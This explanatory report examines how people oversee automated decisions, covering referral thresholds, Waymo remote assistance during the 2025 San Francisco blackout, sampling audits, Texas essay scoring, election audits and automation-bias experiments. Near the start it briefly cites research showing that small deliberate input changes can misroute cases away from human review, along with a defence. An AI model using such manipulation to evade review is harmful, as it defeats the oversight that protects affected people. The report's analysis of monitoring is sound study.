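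Another 2025 paper, *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* by Yannis Montreuil and colleagues, found that small deliberate changes to an input could send a case to the wrong decision-maker or overload an expert. The paper also proposes a defence. The finding matters most where someone, such as a fraudulent supplier, has a reason to avoid scrutiny.

An h(x) learned from last year's staff can also go out of date. If the clerk who phones the building sites leaves, the software will keep sending building invoices to a successor who may not know whom to call.

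### One radiologist or two

Some of the best evidence on referral comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to a process that used AI.

The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect cancers. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the score determined only whether a second one did.

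Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The detection and workload figures below come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

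| Measure | AI group | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | Baseline |

The reduction in work is about what we would expect from the design. If one mammogram in ten gets the top score, 100 mammograms need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45 percent fewer.

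The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show that the rate was no more than 20 percent higher with AI, and the trial narrowly did. Most second readings could be dropped without a large increase in missed cancers, but showing that AI reduces missed cancers would require a bigger trial.

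The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant but comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women and only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening would presumably have found many of the rest of these extra cancers in a later round, and some might never have caused symptoms. The panel notes that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and considers this a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is encouraging, but a small invasive tumour can also grow too slowly to matter, and only later screening rounds will show how many did.

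The trial also cannot separate the effects of the AI's two jobs, routing scans and helping radiologists detect cancer. Radiologists in the AI group may have found more cancers because the software pointed to them, and this may have made up for the loss of second readers who would have caught something. A hospital that used the AI only for routing could get worse results.

### Errors that never reach the queue

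Even a perfectly calibrated system lets some errors through without review. Suppose the invoice software handles 100,000 invoices. It is confident about 90,000 of them and gets 1 percent of those wrong. It refers the other 10,000 to the clerks, and would have got 20 percent of those wrong. The clerks then receive 2,000 cases that the software would have got wrong, while 900 mistakes, nearly a third of the total, take effect without review.

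If the software is overconfident and really errs on 3 percent of the invoices it settles alone, 2,700 mistakes get through instead of 900. The clerks would not notice, because their queue contains the same 10,000 invoices. Retraining the software on their decisions would not help much, since those decisions cover only cases where its confidence was already low. To find confident errors, someone has to check a sample of the invoices that the software settled alone.

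Models are often overconfident. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that many networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but gave confidence figures that were much too high. A simple adjustment, fitted on separate cases with known answers, corrected most of the problem, but it is reliable only for cases like those.

Software can rate an unfamiliar case as easy. A classifier typically divides 100 percent among the answers its designers gave it, so a score of 99 percent means only that one answer fitted far better than the others on the list, which may not include the right one. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for a very common type of neural network, confidence can approach certainty as an input moves further from the training data. An invoice in a new format might get a high score because one feature resembles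 invoices the software has paid many times. That score would keep it from reaching a clerk, who would notice the strange format immediately.

Engineers can add a separate test that refers a case to a person if it doesn't resemble the training data. This helps with strange formats, but less with a fraudulent invoice that closely copies a genuine one.

Mammography shows how hard it can be to count confident errors. The study that compared versions of a screening model used past mammograms from women whose later diagnoses were known. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, 93.5 percent compared with 87.1 percent for the older version, but both gave it to only about 45 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer would have had only one reader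 with either version.

But not all of those low scores were mistakes. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women in Switzerland with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31 percent), even though they knew the women had later been diagnosed with it. The other 82 had no visible signs, so a second reader would probably not have helped.

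### Remote help for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis refer hard cases to remote staff during a journey. If a car comes to an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a remote centre, where an available agent looks at the car's camera images, answers a question or suggests a path, and then takes the next request from any car. Agents at Waymo, the largest American operator, depend on the car to detect that it needs help, because they don't follow particular cars or watch for trouble.

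Waymo said in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about 43 cars, or somewhat fewer on the road, since some are always parked or charging. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, including the time agents spend waiting. So the agents can't be steering the cars for most of the journey, which some critics suspect they do. But these figures don't show how often the cars ask for help. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this in February 2026, and all of them declined to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

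The companies mostly agree that the vehicle stays in control when remote staff give advice. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says that staff at Aurora, a driverless truck company, can only advise, and that a truck must be able to stop safely if nobody replies. May Mobility, Zoox and Waymo also told Markey that their vehicles make the final decision and can reject advice. Waymo added that the car usually resolves its own question before an agent answers.

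Tesla is the main exception, as its remote staff may drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take over only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company said in February that nobody had used it outside training.

Keeping the car in control makes signal delays less dangerous. Waymo's signals take about 150 milliseconds one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds to the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. At 30 mph a car covers more than three metres in 250 milliseconds. This delay would be a serious problem for a person trying to steer, but it matters much less for someone answering a question about a road closure.

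A car's ability to reject advice is a weaker safeguard than the companies suggest. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that, after an agent gave it incorrect information, illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way, but it has little basis for rejecting an answer when it requested help because it could not determine the answer itself. In such cases the outcome depends largely on the agent's error rate, h.

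### When many cases turn hard at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

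More than 1,500 cars stalled for two minutes or longer while they waited for an answer, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to go out and retrieve more than 60 of the cars. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

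This can happen quickly. Suppose 70 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 140 a minute, so at 100 requests a minute hardly anyone waits. If requests double to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After half an hour, 1,800 requests are in the queue, a new one will wait about 13 minutes, and the delay is still growing.

A staffing ratio based on ordinary days relies on cars running into difficulty more or less independently. In a blackout, every car in the area faces the same hard decision at once. The invoice clerks could face a similar surge if a large supplier changed its billing format overnight, but invoices can wait in a queue, while a stopped car can block an ambulance.

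The threshold formula can include this. If waiting for a person causes harm worth d, referral pays only when

q > h + (c + d)/L

With h at 3 percent, c at $20 and L at $100,000, the threshold is about 3 percent when nobody has to wait. If the delay would do $5,000 of harm, the threshold rises to about 8 percent. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had far fewer cars and had chosen to be especially cautious. Its threshold made sense with a short queue but was too low on the night of the blackout.

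Waymo has since given its cars information about power outages so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively", which in effect raises the threshold for asking a person. This should shorten the queue, but it also means that people check fewer crossings, in conditions that are unusual for the software as well. Waymo said the 7,000 crossings passed without incident, which supports the change, although it has not said how many of them an agent confirmed first.

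Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stall looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A company can watch the queue and take cars off the road before the agents fall behind. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available taxis, call in more staff or move requests to another centre. Waymo told city supervisors in March that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not give numbers.

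More agents might not have cleared the streets quickly. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted in a post that some of the stalled taxis were blocking others. An agent who gets a request from the third car in a line cannot help it until someone moves the first, and a system that treats each car as a separate case may not handle them in the right order.

People who wanted to report a problem also had to wait. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. A California law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a line that reaches a person within 30 seconds.

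Three days after that deadline, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. It isn't clear whether slow remote assistance was to blame this time. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) reports that the mayor wants companies to prove they can handle large crowds and changing traffic before they deploy cars at major events. A useful test would need to include the remote centre handling requests from hundreds of cars at once.

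## Spot checks after the fact

Spot checks can find errors that the software made with high confidence, which referral misses, because they sample from all its decisions. They come too late to prevent harm in the cases they examine, but 300 well-chosen cases out of 100,000 can reveal a good deal about the rest.

### From a sample to a decision

Suppose a city uses software to decide 10,000 applications for parking permits a month. An auditor picks 400 at random from a list of all the past month's decisions. A reviewer then decides each of those applications from the original documents without seeing the software's answer, because people who see it tend to follow it. A reviewer who has to judge the answer itself, such as a chatbot's reply, can't avoid seeing it, but can first write down what a good reply would contain.

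If the comparison shows that 12 of the 400 sampled decisions were wrong, the estimated error rate is 3 percent. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 5.2 percent.

The city needs a rule for acting on the estimate, agreed on before anyone sees the result. It might keep the software running if the estimate is below 2 percent, retrain it between 2 and 5 percent, and switch it off above 5 percent and have staff redo the month's refusals. Without such a rule, the 3 percent estimate goes into a report and nothing changes. A manager who chooses the threshold afterwards will be tempted to pick one that the software has passed.

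The rule should also require someone to go back and look for past errors. An error rate of 3 percent implies about 300 wrong decisions that month, and the check has identified only 12 of them. Retraining the software does not help the other applicants, about 288 people, whose decisions were wrong.

### How many cases to check

If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one error, a reviewer needs

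(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, a reviewer needs a random sample of 299 cases to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. If 0.1 percent are wrong, the reviewer needs 2,995. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives a good approximation of the sample size. Similarly, dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate when no errors are found, so a team that checks 300 random cases and finds nothing wrong can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent.

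These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only a share k, as tends to happen when errors are rare, p becomes kp. With an error rate of 1 percent and a catch rate of 60 percent, the reviewer needs 498 cases instead of 299. An organisation can estimate k by planting cases with known errors in the sample.

"Check 10 percent" is a poor rule because the sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions, unless that total is small. An office that makes 500 decisions would check 50 and, at an error rate of 1 percent, have only about a 40 percent chance of seeing an error. A platform that makes 10 million would check a million, far more than it needs to estimate its overall error rate.

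Sampling cannot rule out very rare disasters. If one decision in a million is catastrophic, a reviewer needs to check about 3 million cases for a 95 percent chance of encountering one. At 100 cases a day, that would take 82 years.

Rare disasters may account for most of the expected harm from an automated system. Suppose 1 percent of decisions contain an ordinary error that costs $50, and one in a million causes a loss of $100 million. The ordinary errors cost an average of 50 cents per decision, and the disasters cost $100. A sample of a few thousand cases would measure the ordinary errors quite well but would almost certainly include none of the disasters, which account for more than 99 percent of the expected loss. To guard against such losses, an organisation has to set limits in advance or test the system on situations designed to make it fail.

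### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers worked out most of the methods for spot checks a century ago. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Telephone Laboratories developed acceptance sampling, a way to judge a batch of parts by testing only some of them, and described it in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). Testing every part was expensive, and testing some products, such as fuses, destroys them.

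The inspector draws n parts from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than c of them are defective. With n = 80 and c = 2, a batch with 1 percent defective parts passes about 95 percent of the time. A batch with 5 percent defective parts passes 23 percent of the time, and one with 7 percent passes about 8 percent of the time. In Dodge and Romig's scheme, inspectors checked every part in a failed batch and replaced the defective ones.

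Setting c at zero also stops good systems. Suppose a city checks 299 decisions a month and switches its software off if it finds a single error. Software that errs once in 1,000 decisions would fail the check about one month in four. Staff who see a good system stopped that often will probably start to ignore the rule. Allowing a few errors in a larger sample separates good systems from bad ones more reliably, but it requires more reviews.

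A factory can also keep a batch in the warehouse until the inspector has finished, but most users of decision software don't have that option. By the time someone samples last month's refusals, the applicants have already received their letters.

### Random, stratified and targeted samples

Reviewers who have time for only 1,000 cases will want to check the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose a benefits agency makes 100,000 decisions. Of these, 5,000 concern people with irregular incomes, and the software gets 10 percent of those wrong. It gets 0.5 percent of the other 95,000 wrong, which makes 975 errors in all. The agency doesn't know these rates, but it suspects that the software makes more errors when incomes are irregular.

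| How the agency chooses 1,000 cases | Errors it can expect to find | What it can conclude about the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all decisions | About 10 | An unbiased estimate of 0.975% |
| Only from irregular incomes (targeted) | 100 | Nothing reliable; the sample's own rate is 10% |
| 500 at random from each group (stratified) | About 52 | An unbiased estimate of 0.975%, after weighting |

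Targeted checks find ten times as many errors as random checks. But a newspaper that mistook the 10 percent error rate among targeted claims for the overall rate would overstate the problem tenfold, and the agency would learn nothing about the 475 errors among ordinary claims.

Stratified sampling avoids this because the agency knows each case's chance of selection. It reviewed one in 10 irregular claims and one in 190 ordinary claims, so each error it found counts as 10 in the first group and 190 in the second. The expected total is 50 × 10 + 2.5 × 190, or 975. In this example, the stratified estimate is about as precise as the purely random one, and the agency finds five times as many errors it can correct. The weak point is the ordinary group, where one more or one fewer error in the sample changes the estimate by 190.

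An auditor who picks cases because they "look odd" cannot calculate these weights. People who want to cheat can also learn what looks odd to an auditor and avoid it, but they cannot reliably avoid a random draw.

### Machine-scored essays in Texas

Texas combines random and targeted checks when it marks STAAR, its annual school exams. A redesign in 2023 gave the exams six to seven times as many questions with written answers, and software began scoring those answers in December 2023. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 the next year. The Austin Chronicle reports a larger drop of almost 10,000 scorers, from about 15,000, and puts the savings at about $9.8 million.

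Software first scores every English-language written answer on Texas's STAAR tests. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), trained human scorers then rescore at least 25 percent of answers, and their scores replace the software's. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that people were still reviewing at least a quarter of answers.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and writing exams, covers 9.69 million answers. People scored 28.2 percent of them, but most of these were referrals rather than spot checks. Only 9.6 percent of all answers went to people at random. Another 16.4 percent went to them because the software had low confidence in its score, and 2.3 percent because of something unusual, such as words that were not in the software's training data. The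 human scorers did not see the software's score in any of these cases.

For short answers, the report compares how often the software matched the human score with how often two people matched each other.

| Sample of short answers | Software and person agreed | Two people agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Low confidence | 72.5% | 78.9% |

Targeting low-confidence answers produced a higher estimate of how often software and people disagree. They disagreed on 27.5 percent of the answers in the low-confidence sample, more than twice the 12.9 percent in the random sample. The low-confidence answers were also harder for people, who agreed with each other less often.

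A few days after the exams closed, the state's contractor, Cambium, retrained the software on part of the random sample and rescored every student's answers before the agency reported results. Cambium had also set thresholds for identifying poorly performing questions. A short-answer question, for example, fell short if the software's rate of agreement with people was more than 5.25 percentage points below the rate at which people agreed with each other.

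One tenth-grade question shows why a rule should specify which sample counts. On 1,919 answers that Cambium had kept out of the retraining, the software was 7.1 points below the human rate and missed the threshold. On the full random sample of about 45,000, which included answers used in the retraining, it was 4.6 points below and passed.

The random check also excluded essays that the software gave an automatic zero, because none of them went on to a human scorer. The sample therefore cannot show how many of them deserved points. About 10 percent of all essays, and nearly 16 percent in third grade, received these zeros, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or largely copied the exam's text. The check also could not reveal mistakes in questions that the software does not score. In September 2026, nine schools and five districts received higher state ratings after experts rescored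 answers of a single number, word or phrase, which the state marks separately.

School districts have drawn much more negative conclusions from their own checks. In 2025 Dallas asked for people to rescore more than 5,400 written answers, and about 35 percent received higher scores. *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, by the Texas teachers' association ATPE, puts the share at 85 percent for third-grade tests in Dallas and treats the results as reason to seriously doubt the software.

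But Dallas had chosen which answers to send. A district will tend to pick scores that look too low, and some of those will rise on any second reading, because two people often disagree about an essay. In the state's random sample from the year before, the software was not generally harsher on third-graders than people were. It gave their essays slightly fewer points for grammar and spelling (1.39 against 1.54, out of 4) and slightly more for ideas (1.99 against 1.93, out of 6). Still, 85 percent is a lot to attribute to chance and selection. Checking a random sample of the 2025 third-grade essays would show whether the software scored them too low.

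Rescoring also can't settle whether the software or the human scorer was right. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* quotes an opinion by the Texas judge Scott Brister, who wrote that a rescore shows whether the two agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". The same objection applies to the state's own accuracy figures, which measure agreement with a human scorer.

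Texas has since added a check based on what is at stake for the student. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level, as the Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts. A law will require this from the 2027–28 school year, when a new test replaces STAAR, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). This directs human effort to the essays where one point matters most. But it covers only students just below a boundary, so it will find errors that placed students a level too low and miss those that placed them too high.

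### Risk-limiting election audits

In most American elections, scanners read paper ballots and software adds up the votes. In a risk-limiting audit, people check a random sample of the paper ballots against the machine result, and keep checking more ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The full count replaces the machine's result if they differ. Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark explain the method in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-limiting Audits* (2012). In 2017, Colorado became the first state to use it statewide.

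Before the audit, officials choose a risk limit, α, which is the largest chance they will accept that the audit confirms a wrong winner. If α is 10 percent and the machines reported the wrong winner, the audit has at least a 90 percent chance of leading to a full hand count.

The sample size depends on the margin, which is the winner's lead in votes divided by the number of ballots. Suppose the reported margin is 2 percent. Misreading one ballot can change the lead by at most two votes, so the machines must have misread at least 1 percent of ballots for the wrong candidate to have won. Errors that common will soon show up in a random sample. If the margin is 0.2 percent, errors on one ballot in 1,000 could be enough to change the result, so auditors have to look at many more ballots to find them.

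In the most efficient version, auditors compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of that same ballot. If they find no discrepancies, Stark's method lets them stop when

(1 − m/2γ)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≈ 2γ ln(1/α) / m

Here γ is a number slightly above 1 that lets the audit tolerate a few discrepancies. Lindeman and Stark use 1.03905, which makes the formula about 4.8/m at a 10 percent risk limit. Apart from γ, this is the formula for finding at least one error, with m/2 in place of the error rate.

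Many places cannot match a paper ballot to its machine record. Auditors there can use ballot polling, which checks whether the reported winner is ahead in a sample of the paper ballots. *BRAVO* (2012), by Lindeman, Stark and Vincent Yates, gives a method that, for two candidates, needs an average of about 2 ln(1/α) / m² ballots if the reported result is right.

| Margin | Ballots to compare with machine records | Ballots to poll, on average |
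|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | About 460 |
| 2% | 240 | About 11,500 |
| 0.2% | About 2,400 | About 1.15 million |

When the margin is a tenth as large, the comparison sample grows tenfold and the polling sample a hundredfold. At a margin of 2 percent, each ballot on which auditors find that the machine overstated the winner's lead by one vote adds about 70 ballots to the comparison sample, and each two-vote overstatement adds about 340.

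Georgia's presidential race in November 2020 was so close that the state checked the result by counting every ballot by hand. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about 14,000 votes out of 5 million, or 0.28 percent, and ballot polling would have required a sample of about 590,000 ballots. The hand count confirmed that Biden had won and found several thousand votes that some counties had left out of their original totals.

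These audits avoid the problem of rare disasters because they only need to detect errors numerous enough to change the winner, and the margin of victory determines how many that is. A benefits agency has no such threshold, because each wrong refusal harms someone even if the total is small.

An audit also relies on the paper ballots recording voters' choices correctly. In some places, including Georgia's polling stations, voters make their choices on a touchscreen that prints the ballot. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Matthew Bernhard and colleagues ran a mock election in which the machines changed one vote on every printed ballot. Only 6.6 percent of participants who weren't prompted to check the printout told a poll worker that something was wrong. An audit of those ballots could confirm that they were counted accurately, but it wouldn't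 reveal that votes had been changed.

### Three months of reading chat logs

Election auditors usually know what counts as an error and that enough errors will lead to a full count. The reviewers in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) were not certain what counted as an error or whether finding enough of them would lead to action. The study followed eight tutors on a university statistics course, where 159 students had 2,493 interactions with an AI learning assistant over the semester. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

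The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. In week 9 they made six changes to the system:

- a filter for choosing conversations, for example by length
- a button to save a conversation for later
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' own feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way to send a message to the student
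- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback so far, which mainly told it to explain less and give away less in its hints

The tutors found the workload manageable but the work repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". They also didn't know whether their comments had any effect. For most of the semester the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality first. The comments changed the assistant only once, in the week 9 revision. Tutors particularly valued the filter and the sharing page. In the questionnaires, seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, but the doubts about impact persisted.

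The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. A better screen can show tutors that they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that somebody in charge still has to decide what the assistant should do. Until then, there is no error rate to estimate, because tutors don't agree on which answers are errors.

The study covered eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, so it can identify problems but not show how common they are. It reports how the work felt to the tutors but not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, so the new features may have made the work more pleasant without making it more effective.

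Letting tutors choose the conversations that interest them makes the assistant's performance harder to measure. Their sample isn't random, so nobody can work out what their findings imply about the conversations they skipped. The course could assign three of each tutor's five weekly conversations at random and let the tutor choose the other two.

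## How often reviewers catch the machine's errors

An organisation can estimate what share of mistakes reviewers such as the statistics tutors catch by planting known errors in their ordinary work. If a reviewer corrects 30 of the 50 planted errors, the catch rate k is about 60 percent, although with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be from 45 to 73 percent.

The organisation also has to count the correct outputs that the reviewer changes, because someone who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. Let w be the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly overturns. If the machine is wrong in a share p of cases, the reviewer removes errors from a share pk of all cases and adds errors to a share (1 − p)w. If both kinds of error do equal harm, review helps only when

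pk > (1 − p)w

Suppose software gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer catches 12 of those errors but also overturns 3 percent of the 980 correct decisions, or about 29. Review has raised the number of errors from 20 to 37. At these rates of software error and detection, review improves accuracy only if the reviewer overturns less than about 1.2 percent of correct decisions. A higher rate may still be acceptable if a missed error does much more harm than a wrongful override, as when the decision is whether to bomb a house.

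### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Some of the best-known measurements of automation bias come from a flight simulation. For *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students steer with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of the students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times when it should have spoken up and gave a wrong prompt six times. Skitka's final report to NASA gives these averages:

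| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| Six events that the aid failed to announce | Missed 2.44 (41%) | Missed 0.18 (3%) |
| Six wrong prompts that the instruments contradicted | Followed 3.92 (65%) | Received no prompts |
| All 100 events | Handled 88.7 correctly | Handled 83.7 correctly |

Students using the aid caught about 35 percent of its wrong prompts, even though the information they needed was on the same screen. They still did better overall than students without the aid, because it was usually right. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how much harm its rare failures do.

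On average, the students thought the aid gave correct directions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94, so they had not simply overestimated its reliability. In a later experiment, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down, and told them how reliable each was. On average, these students showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and preferred the computer's answer.

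Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely warned of an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. Afterwards they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so asking reviewers how they would respond to a faulty output is a poor way to estimate k.

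### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A reviewer of accurate software sees mostly correct outputs. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. They were also much quicker to decide that nothing was there when tools were rare.

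Training does not remove the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just learned to search luggage. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied millions of searches for much rarer objects. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players of a baggage-screening game found 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

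One explanation is that people see rare targets as well as common ones but demand more evidence before reporting them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe this shift as a consistent finding of earlier research. They also cite experiments with road hazards and blood cells in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that no target was there, so people learn not to expect one. After an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses more to lapses in attention. Both explanations could be right, but they suggest different remedies, since a break may restore attention without changing what a reviewer expects to find.

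If checking software works like visual search, the catch rate, k, falls as the software improves. An organisation that measured a catch rate of 80 percent on last year's model can't assume the same rate for a new model that makes a tenth as many errors. The new model may still be safer, because the drop in errors can outweigh the lower catch rate. In the 2005 experiment, people missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rare, but they missed a tool in only 0.3 of every 100 images, compared with about 3.5 when tools were common. These percentages don't apply directly to reading a benefit claim, which is quite different from looking for a hammer in a cluttered picture.

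### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

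On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this can happen. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both.

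| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These figures put limits on k and w, since the accuracy of the combination is (1 − p)(1 − w) + pk, where p is the AI's error rate. In the bird task, the AI alone was wrong 27 percent of the time and people raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so they must have corrected at least 17/27, or 63 percent, of its mistakes (k). In the hotel review task, accuracy fell by 4 points from the AI's 73 percent, so people must have overturned at least 4/73, or 5.5 percent, of its correct answers (w). If they also caught a third of its mistakes, they must have overturned about 18 percent of its correct answers.

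Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. If so, review may work worst where the machine is strongest. The experiments all predate mid-2023 and AI has improved a great deal since, so it probably outperforms people at more tasks now. But the results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office or hospital.

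Some errors, such as discrimination, are hard to see in a single case. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, although their own prejudices still had an effect.

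A manager who reviews an automated system's recommendation to hire a man over a similarly qualified woman may find it reasonable. The bias becomes clear only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations. A spot check that looks for patterns across the system's recommendations could therefore find discrimination that case-by-case approval misses, even if the reviewers are careful.

### Doctors with faulty advice

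Researchers can test doctors by giving them deliberately wrong advice about cases with known answers. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was correct, the radiologists chose the correct rating about 80 percent of the time, whatever their experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group chose correctly 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

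Training in AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases.

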